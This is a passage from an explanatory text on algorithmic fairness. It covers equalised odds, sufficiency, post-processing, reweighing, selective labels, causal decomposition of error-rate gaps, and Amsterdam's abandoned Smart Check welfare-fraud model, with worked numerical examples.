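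Predictor 2 also has equal rates, but its error is still 20%. Producing it requires better information about group 2 than Predictor 1's decisions contain. Suppose a new test splits group 2's 800 rejected applicants into 192 people with a 50% chance of completing and 608 with an 11% chance. If the course admits the 192, it corrects 96 mistakes and makes 96 new ones, which gives Predictor 2. The information may already exist, if Predictor 1's decisions were based on a detailed score that the course discarded.

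Post-processing works better with a score, because the course can choose any point on each group's ROC curve or a mixture of points. In each group it uses two thresholds, admits everyone above the higher one, rejects everyone below the lower one and holds a lottery for those in between. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the best possible estimate from the features and group, no predictor using the same information can satisfy equalised odds with a smaller expected loss than the post-processed one. They still recommend post-processing only after the institution has run out of ways to get better features and data.

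The lotteries also conflict with treating similar people alike, as Small, Sokol and colleagues point out in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, because they create sudden jumps in the chance of approval. An applicant just below the lower threshold has no chance, while someone with nearly the same score just above it enters the lottery. *Relative notions of fairness* argues that randomness can still be acceptable in hiring or lending, where a person can apply elsewhere and will eventually succeed, but is harder to defend when a court decides whether to jail someone before trial.

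### The cost in credit scoring

Hardt and colleagues first tried their method on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, for Asian, white, Hispanic and Black people in the United States. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The imagined lender makes money on groups of borrowers in which more than 82% don't default, so that lending to a defaulter costs it about 4.6 times as much as refusing a good borrower. Hardt and colleagues then calculated the lender's best profit under each of several rules:

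| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| A separate profit-maximising threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal TPR | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not. Equalising TPR removed this difference and cost the lender about 7% of the maximum profit. Equalised odds cost nearly three times as much because the scores predicted best for white applicants and the lender could no longer use that extra accuracy. Equalised odds also made loans slightly harder to get for good borrowers in every group.

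These percentages describe one imagined lender. Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account as the outcome partly because it is common enough to show the difference between the rules. At the usual cut-off for a prime loan, about 18% of people default on some account, but only about 2% default on a new loan.

### Legal limits on group-specific rules

Post-processing requires each applicant's group at the time of the decision, and it can give two people with the same score different chances because of their group. Much anti-discrimination law takes the opposite approach. As Hinsch describes, it lists protected attributes, such as sex and race, that decision-makers should generally not use, and Germany's largest credit bureau, Schufa, leaves gender out of its scores. However, Germany's equal-treatment act of 2006 permits some differences that serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary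 means, and insurers may charge young drivers more. Hinsch thinks the lists can harm the people they protect, since women cause fewer accidents than men on average but pay the same for insurance. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), a law review article, takes a more favourable view of existing discrimination law and finds less need for new rules about algorithms. An institution should establish whether a court would accept a lottery that favours one group before it builds one.

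### Building equal rates into training

Post-processing can also fail because training discarded information that it needs. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example, adapted here to the course. Half of the applicants will complete. Group 1 contains 95% of the completers and 5% of the others, and an entrance test gives the right answer for 90% of people in each group. A model trained to make the fewest mistakes ignores the test and approves everyone in group 1, with an error rate of 5%. Its decisions therefore depend only on group, so post-processing can satisfy equalised odds only by giving everybody the same chance of approval, which gives an error rate of 50%. Approving everyone who passes the test would also satisfy equalised odds, with an error rate of 10%.

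Keeping a probability that combines group and test result would avoid the problem here. But Woodworth and colleagues show that the same failure can occur with squared error if the model may use only one feature, because it will pick group. They recommend training with a limit on the gap in error rates, then post-processing the predictor on fresh data to reduce any remaining gap. Finding the most accurate classifier under such a limit is computationally intractable in general, so they also propose a weaker condition that a developer can train with.

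Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, proves a general result that covers this example. If the features are independent of group given the outcome, and both outcomes occur in both groups, then the most informative predictor that ignores group satisfies separation. Any predictor that is more informative about the outcome fails it.

Xu also shows that if a developer can choose at random between predictors, each equal reduction in the separation gap loses at least as much information about the outcome as the one before. In experiments with neural networks on several datasets, Xu added the separation gap to the training loss as a penalty. On about 45,000 bank records, the models kept nearly all their accuracy until the gap was almost zero, and then their accuracy fell quickly.

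Sampling error is another reason not to insist on a gap of exactly zero, because it makes the estimated separation gap too high on average. Xu's formula implies that, with two groups and 0/1 outcomes and decisions, a predictor that satisfies separation perfectly will show an average gap of about 0.0014 bits in samples of 1,000 people. A developer who pushes the measured gap below this level may be giving up the most accuracy just to remove noise.

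Another approach, reweighing, weights each person in the training data so that group and outcome are independent. In the course example, each completer would count 0.82 times in group 1 and 1.28 times in group 2, and both groups would have a base rate of 41% after weighting. Group alone would then no longer help the model predict completion. Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, extend the method to graded outcomes and prove that it produces separation in the training data under an independence assumption. They also assume that the recorded outcomes are accurate and fair, which they say experts in the field have to judge.

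### Removing information about group

Many developers try to make a model fair by removing information about group from its internal representation, the set of numbers that a neural network computes from the features before making a prediction. They adjust the network until another model can't predict a person's group from these numbers. The representation then has the same distribution in every group, so the predictions do too, which is demographic parity. When base rates differ, enforcing parity can make the error rates less equal. Under parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates, which is 18 points in the course example.

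Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, compared this with removing group information separately among people with the same outcome, which leads to equalised odds. They used five tables of data about people and two diagnoses from chest X-rays. To create large differences in base rates, they deleted half of the positive cases from the group with fewer of them. The equalised-odds gaps were:

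| Data | Ordinary training | Group information removed | Group information removed within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| X-ray, edema | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

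Trying to remove all group information widened the gap in four of the five tables and reduced the area under the ROC curve by 0.07 to 0.19 in all five. Trying to remove it within each outcome narrowed the gap in every table except Communities and Crime, where one group had fewer than 80 people with a given outcome, and reduced the area by at most 0.03. On the X-rays, both methods narrowed the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. Parikh and colleagues think that ordinary training had encoded more about group than the diagnosis required, so some of that information could be removed without harm. None of the methods removed all of the group information.

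Removing group information within each outcome still worsened sufficiency on most of the datasets. On the Adult data, the PPV gap rose from 0.18 to 0.40. Parikh and colleagues warn of another problem in medicine if the sick patients in one group tend to be more seriously ill than those in the other. Forcing the model to represent both sets of patients alike then hides differences in how ill they are, so a doctor could no longer tell from the model's output which of two patients was sicker without also knowing their groups.

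## What the two checks cannot show

The separation and sufficiency checks use only each person's prediction, outcome and group. Hardt and colleagues call such checks oblivious because they ignore the features and how the predictor combines them. If two institutions produce the same joint distribution of prediction, outcome and group, each check gives both institutions the same result, even if one is behaving much worse than the other.

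### Two lenders with identical numbers

Hardt and colleagues construct such a pair of lenders. Each lender serves two groups of equal size, and 88% of group 1 and 12% of group 2 repay their loans.

The first lender has a number for each applicant's financial record. Repayers' numbers vary randomly around an average of 1 and defaulters' around −1, and people with the same outcome have the same spread of numbers in both groups. Group also helps predict repayment, so this lender gets its best score by adding 1 to the number for everybody in group 1 and subtracting 1 for everybody in group 2. If the lender can't use group directly, it can instead use a feature closely tied to group, such as the languages an applicant speaks at home. Hardt and colleagues say this score seems to be "profiling".

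The second lender scores people by income. Income depends on group, but people with the same income are equally likely to repay whatever their group, so the best score uses income alone.

Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of income so that the two lenders' numbers are identical. At both lenders, repayers' scores centre on 2 in group 1 and 0 in group 2, while defaulters' scores centre on 0 in group 1 and −2 in group 2. Both lenders pass the sufficiency check because people with the same score are equally likely to repay in either group. Both fail the separation check because repayers' scores differ between the groups, as do defaulters' scores. If each lender approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, the TPR is 98% in group 1 and 50% in group 2, and the FPR is 50% in group 1 and 2% in group 2.

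Many people who would object to the first lender's score would accept the second's. Subtracting 1 from the scores in group 1 and adding 1 to those in group 2 achieves separation at both lenders. At the first, this leaves the plain financial record, but at the second, it puts two applicants with the same income two points apart because they belong to different groups.

Seeing the features may not help an auditor either. A dataset could have columns for group, financial record and income, with income equal to the sum of the other two, and still fit both causal explanations. The lenders differ in what the columns mean and in which of them causes repayment, and an auditor has to learn that from outside the data.

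### When the recorded outcome is unfair

Both checks treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Ashurst and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using the example of a company that trains a model to score CVs the way its human reviewers do. Every applicant has a degree in maths or statistics. The two degrees are equally valuable, and reviewers give 5 points for either. But they also add a point for men and take one off for women, so every man gets 6 and every woman gets 4.

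The model sees only the degree. Four in five maths graduates are men and four in five statistics graduates are women, so the best score under squared error is the average for each degree:

- maths: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6
- statistics: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4

The model passes the separation check because the check compares men and women to whom the reviewers gave the same score, and there are no such pairs. With equal numbers of men and women, the model's average is 5.36 for men and 4.64 for women. The gap has shrunk from 2 points to 0.72, so ITV is −1.28. The model looks better than the reviewers by both measures, even though it marks statistics down by 1.2 points because women hold most of the statistics degrees. The reviewers never marked statistics down.

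The pass depends on these simple numbers. If reviewers' scores also varied for other reasons, some men and women would have the same score, more of those men than of those women would have maths degrees, and separation would fail.

The model fails the sufficiency check, since men with a prediction of 5.6 got 6 and women with the same prediction got 4. A developer could fix this by giving the model gender as a feature. It would then predict 6 for every man and 4 for every woman, which would make every prediction correct and pass both checks while fully reproducing the reviewers' bias.

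Ashurst and colleagues detect the penalty on statistics using path-specific effects, which measure how much a change of group would alter a result if the change could act only along chosen causal paths. Here the path runs from gender through degree to the score. We take men as the baseline, give them the women's mix of degrees and change nothing else about them. The reviewers' average doesn't change, because they value the degrees equally, but the model's average falls from 5.36 to 4.64. The path-specific introduced effect is the size of the effect on predictions minus the size of the effect on outcomes, or 0.72 − 0 = 0.72.

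The same thing can happen when the outcome is fair. Suppose reviewers ignore gender and reward coding experience, which the job requires and more of the men have. A model that sees only the degree still gives statistics graduates lower scores, so a statistics graduate with coding experience loses points because many others with that degree lack it. Here, the company could remove the penalty by giving the model each applicant's coding experience.

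### Outcomes for accepted people only

The course in the running example admitted everybody in its trial year. Suppose it had admitted only the applicants whom Predictor 1 approved. It would have outcomes for 500 people in group 1, 400 of whom completed, and for 200 people in group 2, 160 of whom completed. The PPV of 80% in each group would still be exact, but the course couldn't compute NPV or either error rate.

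An auditor who computes the error rates anyway could be misled. Every completer on record was admitted, so the TPR among the people on record is 100% in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a TPR gap measured this way is always zero. The true TPR could be anywhere from 44% to 100% in group 1 and from 17% to 100% in group 2. The lower figures apply if all the rejected applicants would have completed, and 100% applies if none would have.

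Valdrighi and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants have credit scores from 1 to 10, which rise by one after a repaid loan and fall by one after a default. They trained four standard learning methods using outcomes only for approved applicants. One method only maximised profit, and the other three were also meant to limit the TPR gap. All four ended with true gaps between 0.30 and 0.41. The three fairness methods barely improved on the first because the gap they could measure was always zero. When one of them was given everyone's outcomes, it reduced the true gap to 0.05.

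Using a second model to fill in the missing outcomes can also hide a gap if its predictions are wrong. Suppose it predicted that 40 of group 2's 800 rejected applicants would have completed the course, when in fact 160 would have. Since 160 accepted applicants completed it, the group's TPR would appear to be 160/200, or 80%, instead of 50%. Group 1's TPR is also 80%, so the 30-point gap would not appear.

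Valdrighi and colleagues' method gives extra weight to accepted people who resemble rejected ones, and it rewards the lender for accepting a wider range of applicants. In the lending simulation it cut the true gap to 0.03. The lender's funds grew from 1,000 to about 1,250, compared with about 1,620 under the method that only maximised profit. The theory behind the method assumes that every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance. A version that always rejected the least promising applicants, which breaks this assumption, still cut the gap to 0.05 in the simulation.

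An institution can meet that assumption by accepting a few people at random. If the course admitted 80 of group 2's rejected applicants by lottery, or one in ten, about 16 of them would complete it. The estimated TPR for the group would be 50%, with an interval from about 41% to 64%. That interval is wide, but it excludes group 1's TPR of 80%.

Selection bias, the broader category that includes selective labels, also affects research data. Valdrighi and colleagues cite a 2024 audit by Fawkes and colleagues that found it in 85% of fairness benchmark datasets.

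### How the groups are drawn

Predictor 2 approves 80% of completers in both groups. Suppose group 2 is a broad category, such as people with foreign nationality, and 240 of its 320 completers have one background and 80 another. If the predictor approves 216 of the 240 and 40 of the 80, the TPRs are 90% and 50%, but the group's TPR is still 80% and Predictor 2 still passes. *Classification* warns that the categories can cause harm if they are too coarse, too fine, misleading or inaccurate, and that collecting data on who belongs to them can also be a problem.

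Gaps can also disappear when an auditor checks one characteristic at a time. Suppose there are 100 completers in each of the four inner cells, with these TPRs:

| | Men | Women | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the country | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Born abroad | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Everyone | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The predictor passes when checked by sex or by place of birth alone, yet it turns away half of the capable women born in the country and half of the capable men born abroad. An auditor can treat the four combinations of sex and birthplace as separate groups, but ten yes/no characteristics would produce 1,024 groups, most of them too small to measure. *Classification* adds that coding several characteristics as one variable doesn't address intersectionality, the distinctive disadvantages that people in more than one protected category may face.

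Individuals can fare badly even when the averages for their group look right. In Ashurst and colleagues' music course example, adding gender as a feature made men's and women's average scores equal. But the predictor gave a high-aptitude woman who failed the biased initial test a score of only 0.14, although she had a 95% chance of passing the final test.

### Amsterdam's welfare check

Each check describes one population at one time. Suppose that next year 50% of group 2's applicants would complete the course instead of 32%, and that Predictor 1's error rates stay the same. Its PPV in group 2 would rise from 80% to 89% while group 1's stayed at 80%, so the same predictor would fail the sufficiency check it had passed.

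Amsterdam had a more serious version of this problem with Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications on 15 features and flagged the riskiest for investigation. The city left out gender, nationality and age, consulted outside experts, and shared its code and test results with journalists. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what the journalists found.

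Among applicants who did not need investigating, the first model flagged 44% of those who were non-Dutch and 26% of those who were Dutch. Its precision, however, was lower for Dutch applicants, since 40% of those it flagged did not need investigating, compared with 33% of flagged non-Dutch applicants. The city chose a third measure, the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, which was 17.7% for non-Dutch and 13.7% for Dutch applicants.

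The city's measure is the share of a whole group flagged without needing investigation. It equals the group's false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group who did not need investigating, so it isn't an error rate, and equalising it doesn't produce separation. The published figures imply that about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 53% of the Dutch applicants did not need investigating. With those proportions, if the city had equalised its measure exactly, a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would still have been 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as a Dutch one.

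To reduce the bias, the city reweighted its training data. Among cases that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. Afterwards the share of people wrongly flagged was almost the same in both groups. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the government's Algorithm Register, the city reported that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

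The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city's 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction. The first model had been 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, but the reweighted model used in the pilot was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023.

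A difference in base rates explains part of the failure. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A model with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% has a PPV of 80% when half of the cases deserve investigation, but only 23% when 7% do. Lighthouse Reports concludes that a higher threshold would have fixed the excess of flags but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of that bias may be noise, because there were so few applications. The labels were also open to interpretation, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

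The city also missed full-time parents. The first model was already more likely to wrongly flag them than other people, and the reweighting widened that gap. A city spokesperson said the bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had warned before the pilot that correcting for migration background could still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off.

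Even accurate error rates for the model wouldn't have measured what happened to applicants. An employee had to review each flagged application before a second employee could investigate it. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, argue that fairness is a property of the whole decision system, because a prediction affects nobody until someone acts on it. If the reviewing employees had cleared one group more readily than another, the groups would have been investigated at different rates even if the model had flagged them at the same rate.

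Ending the project did not remove bias either. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, and the city's analysis had found that they wrongly investigated women and Dutch nationals more often than others.

### What causal analysis adds

Causal analysis is meant to explain a gap in error rates as well as measure it. In *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, Zhang and Bareinboim divide the gap into three parts. The direct part comes from the predictor's use of group itself, the indirect part from features that group affects, and the spurious part from anything associated with group that is not an effect of it.

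Predictor 1's TPR gap can serve as an example, with invented figures for the steps in between. It approves 80% of group 1's completers and 50% of group 2's. Start with group 1's completers:

1. Change only the group recorded on their forms and run the predictor again. If it now approves 75%, the direct part is 5 points.
2. Also give them the grades they would have had as members of group 2, while keeping them as completers. If approvals fall to 60%, the indirect part is 15 points.
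3. The remaining 10 points, from 60% to group 2's actual 50%, are the spurious part. This might be due to region, if group 2 mostly lives in regions with fewer places to sit the entrance test.

Carey and Wu describe the spurious part by asking how the predictions for two groups with the same outcome would differ if everyone had belonged to the same group. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) works through the direct part for women who should be hired in a hiring example, and finds that it disadvantages them.

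The breakdown distinguishes the two lenders. At the first, the whole 2-point gap between repayers is direct, because the lender adds or subtracts a point for group and the financial record depends on group only through repayment. At the second, the direct part is zero, because the score contains only income. The remedy may also depend on the type of effect. A developer can remove a direct effect from the model, but if the gap comes through school grades, the schools may be at fault.

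Somebody still has to decide which causal paths are acceptable. In a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, the analysts treated a direct effect of gender on admission as unfair and an effect through the choice of department as fair. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) asks the institution to list the paths it regards as a business necessity, and requires the effect along every other path to be zero. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) treats the number of prior offences as a necessity in a reoffending score, and race and age as protected. Someone who thinks the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct would dispute treating prior offences as a necessity.

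An effect can be unfair even if it runs along a path that someone has labelled acceptable. In the CV example, the company might reasonably regard degree as a fair criterion, and the model uses only degree, but it uses it as a proxy for gender. Ashurst and colleagues warn that methods that block an unfair path during training can push its effect onto a path labelled fair. Edström and colleagues guard against this with a second requirement, that the effect along each allowed path must be the same for predictions as for outcomes. The CV model would fail this requirement because changing the mix of degrees moves its average by 0.72 but doesn't change the reviewers' average. Edström and colleagues also show that a predictor meeting both requirements doesn't always exist.

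All of this depends on a causal graph that someone can defend. An auditor with access to the model can carry out step 1 of the breakdown by running the model again. Step 2 needs the grades people would have had if they had belonged to another group, which nobody observes. In the example of the two lenders, both causal stories fit the same numbers, so the data alone can't determine which graph is right.

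Unmeasured causes are the usual weakness, as a study of mortgage applications shows. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) analysed 89,465 applications from New York State and found a racial gap of 7.9 percentage points in denial rates (not error rates). About 77% of the gap ran through applicants' finances, such as their debts relative to income. Rajamanickam presents the other 23%, about 1.8 points, as a lower limit on direct discrimination.

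That limit is uncertain because the study's graph includes unmeasured factors, such as inherited wealth, that affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. Rajamanickam argues that the method allows for them, but the calculation compares applicants of different races whose measured finances are the same. If those applicants differ in inherited wealth, some of the difference in denials is due to wealth, and the true direct effect could be larger or smaller than 1.8 points.

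When the data and the graph can't determine an effect exactly, they may still limit it to a range. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies this idea to direct, indirect and spurious effects. In such cases, a range that includes zero direct discrimination describes what the data support more accurately than a single figure such as 23%. An auditor who reports a single figure should publish the graph used to calculate it and repeat the calculation under any other graph that people who know the institution find plausible.
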